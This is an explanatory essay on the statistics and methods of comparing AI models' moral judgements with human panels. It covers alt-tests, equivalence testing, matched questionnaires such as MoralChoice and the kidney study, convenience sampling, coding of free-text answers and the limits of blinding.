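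They then tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 real datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. One dataset consists of photographs whose correct labels are known. In nine of the 45 cases on this dataset, the model was at least as accurate as the average person. It passed the test in eight of those nine cases and in none of the other 36. This is good evidence that the test works when questions have right answers, but nobody can run the same check on value-sensitive questions.

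The test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with people. Omar and colleagues also advise against using it when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random starts to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. This rules out many divisive questions. For a set of yes-or-no questions where the majority answers yes to half and no to the other half, alpha reaches 0.2 only when the majorities average about 72 percent.

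AltRA-Test also uses only one model answer per question, and Omar and colleagues leave the comparison of full response distributions to future work. Repeated runs might not reveal much variety anyway. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, score 300 texts three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97 percent of the texts, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores of nine people.

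### Why the majority answer wins

Suppose 70 percent of people choose answer A and 30 percent choose B. Two people picked at random have a 0.7² = 0.49 probability of both choosing A and a 0.3² = 0.09 probability of both choosing B, so they match 58 percent of the time. A model that always chooses A matches a random person 70 percent of the time. It therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even though it never chooses B.

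If p is the majority's share, the model's lead is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

This is positive for any majority short of unanimity. It is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three quarters of people agree.

The alt-test gives the model the same lead. On a panel of three, the person left out differs from the model only when choosing B, 30 percent of the time. In those cases, the model wins if the other two both chose A (0.3 × 0.49, or 14.7 percent of all questions) and loses if both chose B (0.3 × 0.09, or 2.7 percent). Its lead is therefore 12 points before any allowance. With 50 such questions and an ε of 0.1, it would usually pass. A model that chose A at random 70 percent of the time would match the population's split but have no lead over anyone, and it would usually fail.

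Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that when people choose between categories, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the panel's majority answer, and it never loses to any panel member. On a rating scale, the best model gives the panel's average. In the earlier example of a panel split evenly between 1 and 5, a model that answers 3 would therefore beat every member.

AltRA-Test is harder for a model to pass by giving the same answer every time, because alpha corrects for chance agreement. If 80 percent of people say yes to half of the questions and 80 percent say no to the other half, the human alpha is 0.36. Replacing one member of a three-person panel with a model that always says yes lowers alpha to about 0.01. But a model that gives the majority answer to each question raises alpha to 0.52, so it passes easily.

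In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised agreement above the human level. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a model is a better choice than another person from the same pool, which is reasonable if the aim is one good label per item. The suggestion is less convincing for Scruples, a dataset of moral judgements about real-life anecdotes, where alpha rose from 0.38 among humans to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person. A model would produce such a rise if it followed the majority or if it read the anecdotes more carefully than people did.

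### Protecting minority views

Calderon and colleagues accept that minority opinions can matter in subjective tasks, and suggest giving more weight in the scoring to certain people, to certain answers, or to questions where the majority chose an answer that rarely wins a majority. In the example with 70 and 30 percent, weighting questions this way would only cut the model's lead from 12 points to six, if the researcher breaks ties at random. Weighting people or answers could do more, but the researcher has to decide in advance which minority deserves the extra weight.

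Omar and colleagues reply that their test is meant for researchers who need one answer per question and want to keep what the panel has in common. For researchers interested in the disagreement itself, they recommend one of two variants.

The group-wise variant runs the test separately within each group of people. Omar and colleagues tried it on DICES, a conversation-safety dataset, with 13 groups of raters defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among the 22 Latinx raters. The variant needs at least three answers per question from each group, so it doesn't work for a panel of ten that includes only two members of a minority. It also has the majority problem within each group. If every group splits 70 to 30 in favour of A, a model that always answers A has the same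 lead in all of them.

A model passes the equivalence variant only if it changes agreement by no more than the margin in either direction. This variant does not need groups. The model that raised alpha from 0.36 to 0.52 would fail, since the margin there is only about 0.06.

### No significant difference and shown to be similar

Researchers often conclude that a model resembles people because a test found no significant difference. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the two differ unless the data show otherwise.

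| Type of test | What it assumes at the start | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The model and people are the same | They differ |
| Non-inferiority | The model is worse by at least the margin | It is not worse by that much |
| Equivalence | They differ by at least the margin, in either direction | They differ by less than the margin |

A large p-value means only that the data did not rule out the starting assumption.

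He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used an equivalence test to check whether replacing a person with a model changed a panel's alpha. In an equivalence test, unlike a difference test, a low p-value supports similarity. The p-value was 0.004 on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and 0.155 on PolitiFact, which concerns the truth of political statements. The PolitiFact result shows neither that the model and people were alike nor that they differed.

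With a small panel, a test can find no difference even when there is too little data to show that the model and the population are similar. Suppose the model in the secret-keeping example had said yes in exactly 70 percent of a very large number of runs, the same share as the ten people. No test would find a difference. But to show at the usual 5 percent level that the model is within ten points of the population, the 90 percent confidence interval for the population share has to lie between 60 and 80 percent. With ten people, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 44 to 87 percent. If the population share really is 70 percent, the researcher needs about 180 people for an 80 percent chance of showing similarity.

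The equivalence variant of AltRA-Test is also hard to pass. In simulations where the model was exactly as accurate as the people and the margin was slightly wider than usual, the model passed 7 percent of the time with 100 items, 36 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 300. Omar and colleagues warn that a model that fails may still be as good as people, or even better.

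## Matched questionnaires with fixed answers

The tests above require answers that can be counted, which researchers can get by giving people and models the same questionnaire with the same fixed answers. In several such studies, models matched people well on questions where people mostly agree and less well on questions that divide them, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Easy and divisive dilemmas

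Scherrer, Shi and colleagues presented MoralChoice, the survey that includes the white-lie question, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was meant to be clearly better, such as slowing down rather than accelerating when driving toward a pedestrian. The other 680 were meant to be ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

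Three paid annotators checked each clear scenario, and it stayed in the set if at least two agreed that one action was better. This filter is loose, because if 40 percent of people find a scenario ambiguous, at least two of three annotators will still call it clear 65 percent of the time.

Each model answered every scenario in six forms, which combined three wordings with two orders of the actions. A model that always answers "A" looks certain in any single form, but averaging over both orders shows that it has no preference between the actions. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had firm preferences even in many ambiguous scenarios, and they tended to agree with each other. All these models are now out of date. The dataset contains answers only from models, so it can't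 show how people's answers would have split.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a full distribution of human answers. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Ten models, mostly from 2024, judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers then measured the difference between how often people and how often models judged the behaviour acceptable.

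The average gap between human and model answers was about 25 percentage points for the GPT-based models and slightly more for the Claude models. Mixing answers from all the models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models' answers were close to people's when at least 90 percent of people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT-based models and 30 for the mixture.

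Even a model that always gave the majority answer would show a gap that widens with disagreement. Its gap would be 5 points where 95 percent of people agree and 45 points where 55 percent do. The dataset's dilemmas are spread about evenly across five bands of agreement, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent, so this model's average gap would be about 25 points, the same as for the GPT-based models. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that models misunderstand divisive dilemmas.

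The real models did not always choose the majority's answer. At temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer on every run, GPT-4o-mini had an average gap of 34 points. A gap above 25 points means it sided with the minority on some dilemmas.

The questionnaires were also less closely matched than the counts suggest. People read the original posts, while the models read versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. Russo and colleagues had the posts rewritten partly because models sided too readily with the narrator of the originals, even when more than 90 percent of people did not. To check the rewriting, they asked 100 people factual questions about the dilemmas. Those who had read the new versions gave the usual answer 86 to 92 percent of the time. This shows that the rewriting kept the main facts, but the check did not test whether people would judge the new versions in the same way.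 The question also differed, since forum users decided whether the narrator was in the wrong, while the models decided whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

The researchers narrowed the gap by giving each run a different set of values, drawn from those people mention when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Two random samples of 32 people from the same population would differ by about 8 points on average across the five bands, so the 8-point gap was about as small as could be expected. The narrow range of answers was therefore partly due to the original prompt.

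### An option to flip a coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The human answers came from three earlier studies. The nine models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

The first questionnaire had 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model completed it 60 times. The models usually agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer.

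People chose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, but each model did so only between 0.2 and 6 percent of the time. Comparing repeated runs of one model with answers from different people can be misleading, as the secret-keeping example showed. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are studying what happens when many users consult the same system, not treating a model as a population. This defence is reasonable, because 100 hospitals that all asked the same model would almost never favour the less popular patient, while some would if each asked a different person.

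The second questionnaire tested how respondents weigh one trait against another. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem and skin cancer in remission) to make eight patients. The 289 people compared every pair of patients, making 28 choices, and each model did the same 30 times. People and models agreed on which two patients should have the highest priority and which two the lowest. For the four patients in between, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the reverse.

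Some models decided by a single trait, regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour the young, but they might choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. A questionnaire that varied only one trait at a time would have missed this difference, because a respondent who cares slightly about age and one who cares only about age would both choose the younger patient.

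The third set of questions came from a study of 150 people. When one patient was better on every trait, over 90 percent of people typically agreed on which patient to choose, and the models chose the same one. When the traits conflicted in ways that divided people, most models often chose the patient that the human majority had rejected. This is stronger evidence of different priorities than a gap between percentages, since a model that followed the majority would not choose the rejected patient.

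Dickerson and colleagues then added a third option to the first questionnaire: flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the scenarios, but models rarely did. For the models only, the researchers also replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The change of wording affected some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

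People's reasons for choosing the coin are less clear. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) quotes Hosseini, who led the study, suggesting that people may do it because "they don't want to accept agency". Others may be unable to decide, or may have firmly decided that a lottery is the fairest method. The count of coin flips does not distinguish these reasons, so a model that rarely flips could differ from people in its confidence, willingness to take responsibility or view of lotteries.

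Training on human answers made models flip the coin more often. The researchers trained four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each person. The models still missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which people had flipped the coin. People's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the scenarios, so the scenario alone gives few clues about who will flip. A second person might also have missed most of these cases, so the miss rate may be weak evidence about the models.

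### Predicting one person's choice

Dickerson and colleagues compared models mainly with the combined answers of many people. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked whether a model could predict what a single person would choose. Respondents read two short invented biographies and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Each biography described things like work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, which produced 21,270 different pairs.

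The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded anyone who answered too quickly or failed checks for AI use. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match American adults on age, gender, race, education and income. They also gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model in early 2026. The human results could not have been in its training data because they had not yet been published.

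Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person 66 percent of the time when it answered directly and 68 percent when it reasoned first, so its choice was a better guide to a person's choice than another person's was. The paper reports these figures as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36. With two equally popular options, the correlation is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement.

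A model gains this advantage if it usually gives the majority answer, as the previous section showed. People also answer less consistently than models. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they changed their answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the model answering directly and 6 percent with reasoning. Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate inconsistency from real differences in taste. They estimate that people choose as if at random about 30 percent of the time, and that on an average pair, 80 percent of people truly prefer one life and 20 percent the other.

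Random answers hide some of that agreement, so the observed majority averages only 71 percent. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen person 71 percent of the time, not far above GPT-5.4's 68 percent. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the true majority preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 percent when it reasoned. Telling the model a respondent's age, gender, marital status and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions of that person's choices.

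The study also compared how people and the model traded money against other things, by estimating how strongly each detail affected the choice and dividing that by the effect of income. Relative to income, GPT-5.4 answering directly put about 45 percent more weight on a long life than people did and about 31 percent less on avoiding hardship at work, though the data did not rule out equal weights. With reasoning, the model predicted individual choices better, but it put about 127 percent more weight than people did on a long life and 75 percent more on avoiding hardship. A model can thus predict most choices well while poorly estimating how much each consideration matters to people.

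The order of the stories also slightly influenced people's answers. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order influenced it about five times as much, in the opposite direction. The study randomised the order across thousands of pairs, so the effect mostly averaged out. In a questionnaire with a few questions in one fixed order, it could be mistaken for a difference in values.

### What a panel of ten would have shown

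In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave 12 moral dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. In earlier studies, 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered the same dilemmas. The researchers typed the questions into the ordinary chat websites and recorded one answer from each model. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they told it to choose one of the options.

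The paper's tables show each of these single answers as 100 percent, next to percentages based on hundreds of people. Any one of the 1,675 people, counted alone, would also have scored 100 percent, so the models' percentages don't measure how firmly a model favoured its answer. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 71 percent of the time. A conclusion about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" could easily change with the version.

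The human samples are large enough to calculate what a much smaller panel would probably have found. In one dilemma, the respondent finds a wallet and could use the money for urgent expenses. Of the 257 people who read it in Persian, 221 (86 percent) would not keep the money. Another dilemma asks whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five workers. The 211 people who read it in Arabic split almost evenly, 105 against pushing and 106 in favour. Both models answered no to both questions.

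Suppose these shares were exactly right for some population, and a researcher picked ten people from it at random. The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible result:

| People out of ten who say no | Wallet (86% say no) | Footbridge (50% say no) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 36% | 1% |
| 8 | 26% | 4% |
| 7 | 11% | 12% |
| 6 | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 25% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.1% | 38% |

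On the wallet question, a majority of the panel would almost certainly have opposed keeping the money, and the models would have matched that majority. But in 22 percent of panels everyone would have opposed it, so the researcher would not have learned that about one person in seven disagrees.

The footbridge result would have depended mostly on luck. The panel's majority would have agreed with the models 38 percent of the time and disagreed 38 percent of the time, and the panel would have tied in the remaining cases. About a third of panels would have split at least seven to three one way or the other, which would look like a clear preference even though the population has none.

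A seven-to-three split, like the one in the secret-keeping example, is about equally likely for both questions. A researcher who saw seven people say no could not tell from that alone whether the population was nearly united or evenly divided. The models' answers would not help, since they were the same for both questions.

### Twelve puzzles for readers and models

In dynomight's survey, many readers of the blog and eight models answered twelve puzzles, written in three batches that grew steadily stranger. The study is informal but unusually transparent about the small decisions involved in matching a questionnaire.

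The first four puzzles were close to ordinary moral debates. Two were the male chicks and the rich grandmother. The other two were about aborting a fetus with hydrocephalus late in the second trimester and whether parents alone should decide if a 14-year-old can begin a medical gender transition.

The next four were set in 2825:

- An AI could release a virus that would make everyone 10 percent happier and longer-lived, but obsessed with Jaffa cakes, a British snack.
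- An AI could hurl inhabited moons into a star to turn humanity into happy, immortal robots.
- An AI could accept an alien offer to merge all human souls into one perfect being.
- An AI could try to persuade people to be eaten by a giant squid that feels emotions ten trillion times more deeply than they do.

The last four are also set in 2825. In one, an AI creates a second Earth without asking anyone. In another, an AI runs a simulation of an ordinary Earth for people whose planet has been destroyed. In a third, an AI stops a building project because a type of subatomic particle has a 0.0012 percent chance of being conscious. In the fourth, an AI decides not to tell a man called Bob that he is the only conscious being.

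When asking the models to predict Western adults' views, dynomight kept the readers' wording, including typos, but added "Here's an abstract moral question" at the start and "Give a number" at the end. The second addition mainly sets the answer's format, but the first could also affect its content because it makes clear that the scenario of killing a grandmother is hypothetical. Readers did not get that sentence, though most probably did not need it.

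Gemini still refused two of the first four puzzles and, according to dynomight, half of the whole set, so the comparison included eight models on some puzzles and seven on others. If Gemini refused the puzzles where its answer would have been most unusual, leaving it out made the models look more alike than they were.

Some models gave an upper limit instead of a single number. Dynomight replaced each limit with half its value, so "less than 10 percent" became 5 percent. This is sensible when the limit is small, since the error can't be more than half the limit. But "less than 1 percent" and "less than 10 percent" may both mean that almost nobody would agree, and the rule turns them into 0.5 percent and 5 percent, a tenfold difference.

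Readers also gave their own views, which differed from those they expected the average Western adult to hold. Twelve percent personally agreed with killing the grandmother, and 11 percent did not support the rule on chicks.

The models' predictions were fairly close to the readers' average overall but more scattered on the strange puzzles. Dynomight suggests that the models' training data probably included debates like those in the first batch.

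### Why 1,547 readers can be no better than ten people

Dynomight's 1,547 readers are a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and chose to take part. In a random sample of that size, the 12 percent who agreed with killing the grandmother would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for differences between people who read the blog and answer moral puzzles on it and people who do not.

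Suppose 20 percent of a population hold some view, and those people are twice as likely as everyone else to answer a survey. Their answers count double relative to the other 80 percent, so their share of the answers is 40/(40 + 80), or 33 percent. With 1,547 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 36 percent, which excludes the true figure of 20 percent. More answers would only narrow the interval around 33 percent.

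This survey has a typical error of about 13 percentage points, roughly the same as an estimate from ten people chosen at random. A random sample of 100 would have a typical error of four points.

The forum that Russo and colleagues used has over 22 million members, but they note that its users spend time online and are comfortable discussing personal matters in public. Most users probably come from English-speaking Western countries. They also choose which posts to reply to, and can read earlier replies before writing their own.

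Weighting can correct part of the problem. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave more weight to people from groups that were underrepresented in their sample. This works if Prolific users have the same preferences as other people of the same age, gender, race, education and income. In the invented example, if holders of the view were twice as likely to answer as other people within every such group, weighting would leave the estimate at 33 percent.

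A convenience sample is more useful for questions about the sample itself. The answers are good evidence that dynomight's readers see a difference between their own views and other people's. The answers also show that some people accept killing the grandmother, unless everyone who said so was joking or misread the puzzle.

### What fixed answers leave out

The main advantage of fixed answers is that researchers can compare counts directly. They don't have to decide whether a paragraph means yes, and they can apply the same calculation to thousands of human and model answers.

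The list of options partly determines the result. In one version of the trolley problem used by Barabadi and colleagues, respondents could push a man onto the track, divert the trolley so that it killed one worker, or do nothing. Both models chose to divert it. In the footbridge version, which offered only pushing or not pushing, both chose not to push. Read separately, the two results could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models accept killing one person to save several.

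Fixed answers also hide qualifications. A person might help the terminally ill mother in MoralChoice if it were legal and a doctor had confirmed that she was thinking clearly, but the only options are to assist or to refuse. In the kidney study, models could choose "I need more information", but that option did not record which facts were missing, and those could have differed between models that chose it.

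Two respondents may give the same answer for different reasons. One may refuse to push the stranger because killing is always wrong, while another may be willing to push him but doubt that his body would stop a trolley. If respondents were told that the plan was certain to work, only the second would change their answer.

Russo and colleagues could examine reasons because the forum users had explained their judgements and the models had to explain theirs. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in these explanations into 60 categories. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but those ten made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and only 35 percent of people's. Autonomy made up 22 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

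## Free-text answers and panels of experts

Written answers can contain reasons and qualifications that a fixed list of options leaves out, but someone has to read and interpret them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models from 2024 or earlier a post from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The poster's anxious 18-year-old sister had wanted help buying emergency contraception, and the poster had told her to go into the shop and ask for it herself. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the top-rated human comment all blamed the poster, so a count of verdicts would have recorded their answers as identical. But the two models' explanations were about the sister's anxiety, while the comment was about what could happen to her if she went without the pill.

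### Turning paragraphs into counts

A comparison of written answers usually has five steps:

1. The researcher gives people and models the same question and the same length limit, and saves every answer.
2. The researcher removes the names and shuffles the answers, so that readers don't know who wrote which.
3. The researcher writes a coding scheme, which lists the reasons or values to look for and gives a rule for recognising each one.
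4. At least two people, called coders, apply the scheme separately. The researcher measures how far they agree before they discuss their differences.
5. The researcher reveals the sources and compares how often each reason appears in the human and model answers.

Here are two invented answers to the question of whether to keep a friend's secret that could hurt someone. A person writes: "Yes. She trusted me and I'd feel awful telling anyone. If someone was going to get badly hurt I'd have to say something though." A model writes: "It depends on how serious the harm is. Keeping the secret respects your friend's trust, but preventing serious harm should come first. You could encourage your friend to tell the person." The coding scheme below borrows three themes (relational obligation, feelings and harm) from the six moral themes that Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for, and adds three codes.

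| Code | Rule | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default verdict | What the respondent would do knowing nothing more | Keep | None |
| Relational obligation | Gives friendship or trust as a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Feelings | Gives an emotion as a reason | Yes | No |
| Harm | Gives harm to someone as a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Missing fact | Makes the answer depend on something the question omits | Yes | Yes |
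| Third option | Suggests something besides keeping or telling | No | Yes |

Both respondents would reveal the secret to prevent serious harm. The main difference is that only the person has a default. If the researcher had counted "it depends" as a no, the two answers would have looked like opposites.

Coders can disagree even about answers this short. "She trusted me" could count as relational obligation, or as honesty if a coder reads it as an unspoken promise. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders after allowing for chance. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 30 answers gives trust as a reason, and they agree on 24, or 80 percent. One coder finds this reason in 20 answers and the other in 18. Coders who marked answers at random at those rates would agree 53 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.57.

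The correction matters most for rare reasons. If each coder finds a reason in two of the 30 answers, and only one of those answers is the same, they agree on 93 percent of the answers but kappa is just 0.46.

For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 Americans why they thought certain passages came from a computer. Two trained coders sorted the comments into themes chosen in advance, such as formal or casual, thorough or sparse, and rational or emotional. Only the rational-or-emotional theme reached moderate agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.65 (which gives partial credit for near misses), so the researchers did not analyse the others. A trial on a few dozen comments might have shown which themes were unclear in time to rewrite them.

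When there are thousands of answers, researchers often automate the coding, which raises the question of whether a program can replace a human coder. Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained six small language models, one per theme, on Reddit posts that other researchers had already labelled. In the models' coding, most of the chatbots appealed to fairness more often than Reddit users did and to feelings less often. This fits the invented answers above, but the evidence is fairly weak. Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained the models on posts that describe a dilemma but used them to code explanations of a verdict, and they checked only about 100 of the results by eye.

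Coding free-text answers can reveal differences that readers' preferences do not. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, readers preferred the model's feedback on a performance to a person's 66 percent of the time. Coding showed that the models hedged more than people did, even in positive feedback. But the preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in their politeness strategies, so the preferences alone would not have revealed the hedging.

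### Guessing who wrote an answer

Removing the names does little good if the writing still reveals the author. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected yes-or-no decisions and written justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, running each version 30 times per scenario. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The others included "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, and "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge.

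Another 153 people then read about 45 answers each, knowing that some came from AI. They guessed the source of each answer, with a small bonus for each correct guess, and recorded whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time when the model was text-davinci-002 and 71 percent when it was the newer text-davinci-003, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

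The models' justifications were longer, had fewer typos and used the first person less. They also tended to repeat the question's wording, often starting with whether the action was "appropriate". When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typos, accuracy fell below 60 percent on the personal dilemmas, though it stayed above chance. The 77 people who read this version still took typos as a sign of a human author, even though the human and model answers now had about the same number of them.

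Readers tended to disagree with justifications that contained cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save", and in the rewritten set they also took such words as a sign of AI. But the models' answers favored sacrificing one person for several no more than people's answers did, and in the personal dilemmas text-davinci-003's answers favored it less.

Readers agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, regardless of who had written them. This could be prejudice against AI, but the same people reported both their guess and their agreement, so they may instead have attributed answers to AI because they found them cold or wrong. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing the same answer to different readers with randomly assigned labels. The models date from 2022, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the detection rates may not hold for newer ones.

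Aharoni and colleagues reduced the problem by not mentioning AI at first. Their participants compared ten pairs of passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. In each pair, one passage was by an undergraduate and the other by GPT-4. Only seven of the 286 participants suspected a non-human author. On average, participants agreed more with GPT-4's passages and rated them more intelligent, trustworthy and fair.

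The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Participants correctly identified that passage about 71 percent of the time, averaged over the ten pairs. They might have given lower ratings if they had known from the start.

The researchers also chose the best human passages from 68 students' answers, partly by how much the two selectors agreed with them, but used GPT-4's first answer each time. GPT-4 therefore did well against unusually good human answers. The same selection would be a serious flaw in a study of how people's values differ from a model's, because it favours students who share the selectors' views.

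### How much blinding can achieve

Imperfect blinding can leave part of coders' bias in place. Suppose coders are 10 percentage points less likely to call an answer thoughtful when they believe AI wrote it. If they could see the sources, the models would score 10 points too low relative to people. If they instead guess correctly 71 percent of the time for both sources, they attribute 71 percent of the models' answers and 29 percent of people's answers to AI. The gap between those shares is 42 points, so 42 percent of the bias remains and the models score about four points too low. At 60 percent accuracy the error is two points, and collecting more answers would not reduce either error.

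Coding narrow facts reduces this bias. A coder's opinion of AI is less likely to affect their judgement of whether an answer mentions harm than of whether it is well reasoned. After the coders finish, the researcher can also ask them to guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer, and report how often they were right.

Making the answers look more alike also helps. Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar in both sets, deleted phrases such as "In my opinion" and asked GPT-4 for no more than 600 characters. GPT-4's answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and 70 percent of participants named length as a difference they noticed.

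Heavier editing can change what the comparison measures. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, readers agreed more with the models' answers than with people's on the personal dilemmas, until the researchers shortened the answers and added typos. The editing probably affected both how convincing the answers were and how easy they were to identify. In the invented example, removing the first person would delete "I'd feel awful", the only evidence for the feelings code. A researcher could have one pair of coders read the originals and another pair read edited copies, then check whether the comparison gives the same result.

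### Matching verdicts and judging reasons

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's. Fewer than half asked the models to justify their verdicts. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

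Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching verdicts is a poor measure of moral reasoning. When reasonable people disagree, there may be no single correct verdict to match. Even a perfect match could come from predicting what people say. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions, including their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and whether the reasons for them are good.

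This objection to using agreement as a score for moral competence is convincing. It matters less for a researcher who wants to know how often users would receive advice that most people reject, because that is a question about verdicts. Judging reasons also brings back some of the disagreement that made verdicts hard to score. For example, a judge who thinks loyalty hardly matters will probably find "she trusted me" a poor reason.

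Kilov and colleagues used a version of this approach in two experiments. The first used 12 short scenarios from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer receives a poor and possibly harmful product and must choose between warning the public and protecting a relationship with the company. The scenario states both considerations, so respondents don't have to identify them.

The researchers recruited 22 people from the general public, who each answered three scenarios. They also ran six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 590 people then saw two answers at a time and chose the better one on each of five skills: picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and naming further information that would help.

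The second experiment used 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. A secret-keeping question in this style might describe a dinner with a friend, including the menu and the weather, and mention in passing that the friend has stopped taking some medication. Another 22 members of the public and 12 professional philosophers answered, and 586 people compared the answers.

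The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the answers from the general public:

| Skill | Standard scenarios | Scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out relevant facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
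| Naming further information | 4 better | 1 better |

The estimates imply that people comparing how well the answers pick out relevant facts would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 percent of the time in the standard scenarios and 41 percent in the new ones.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard scenarios overstate models' moral skill because the hardest part is already done. This is plausible, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not. The human answers also came from different people in each experiment, and every model's score depends on how good those answers were.

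The human side was also smaller than the number of participants suggests. Each scenario received four to six answers from the general public, and the researchers kept only the one they judged best. For each model, they used the first answer. Because this selection favored the human answers, the models' lead in the first experiment is more impressive than it looks, and their deficit in the second is less telling than it looks. Each group had only 12 texts per experiment. Hundreds of judges can establish which of those texts people prefer, but not whether another 22 people would have written better ones.

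### What philosophers add

The philosophers' answers were not significantly better or worse than the general public's on any of the five skills. This is only weak evidence that training in philosophy makes no difference. The judges were ordinary members of the public, who may not reward a distinction that another philosopher would notice. The selection also slightly favoured the general public, because the researchers chose the best of three philosophers' answers but the best of about five from the public. If both groups wrote equally well and quality followed a bell curve, this difference in selection would put the public ahead by about a third of a standard deviation.

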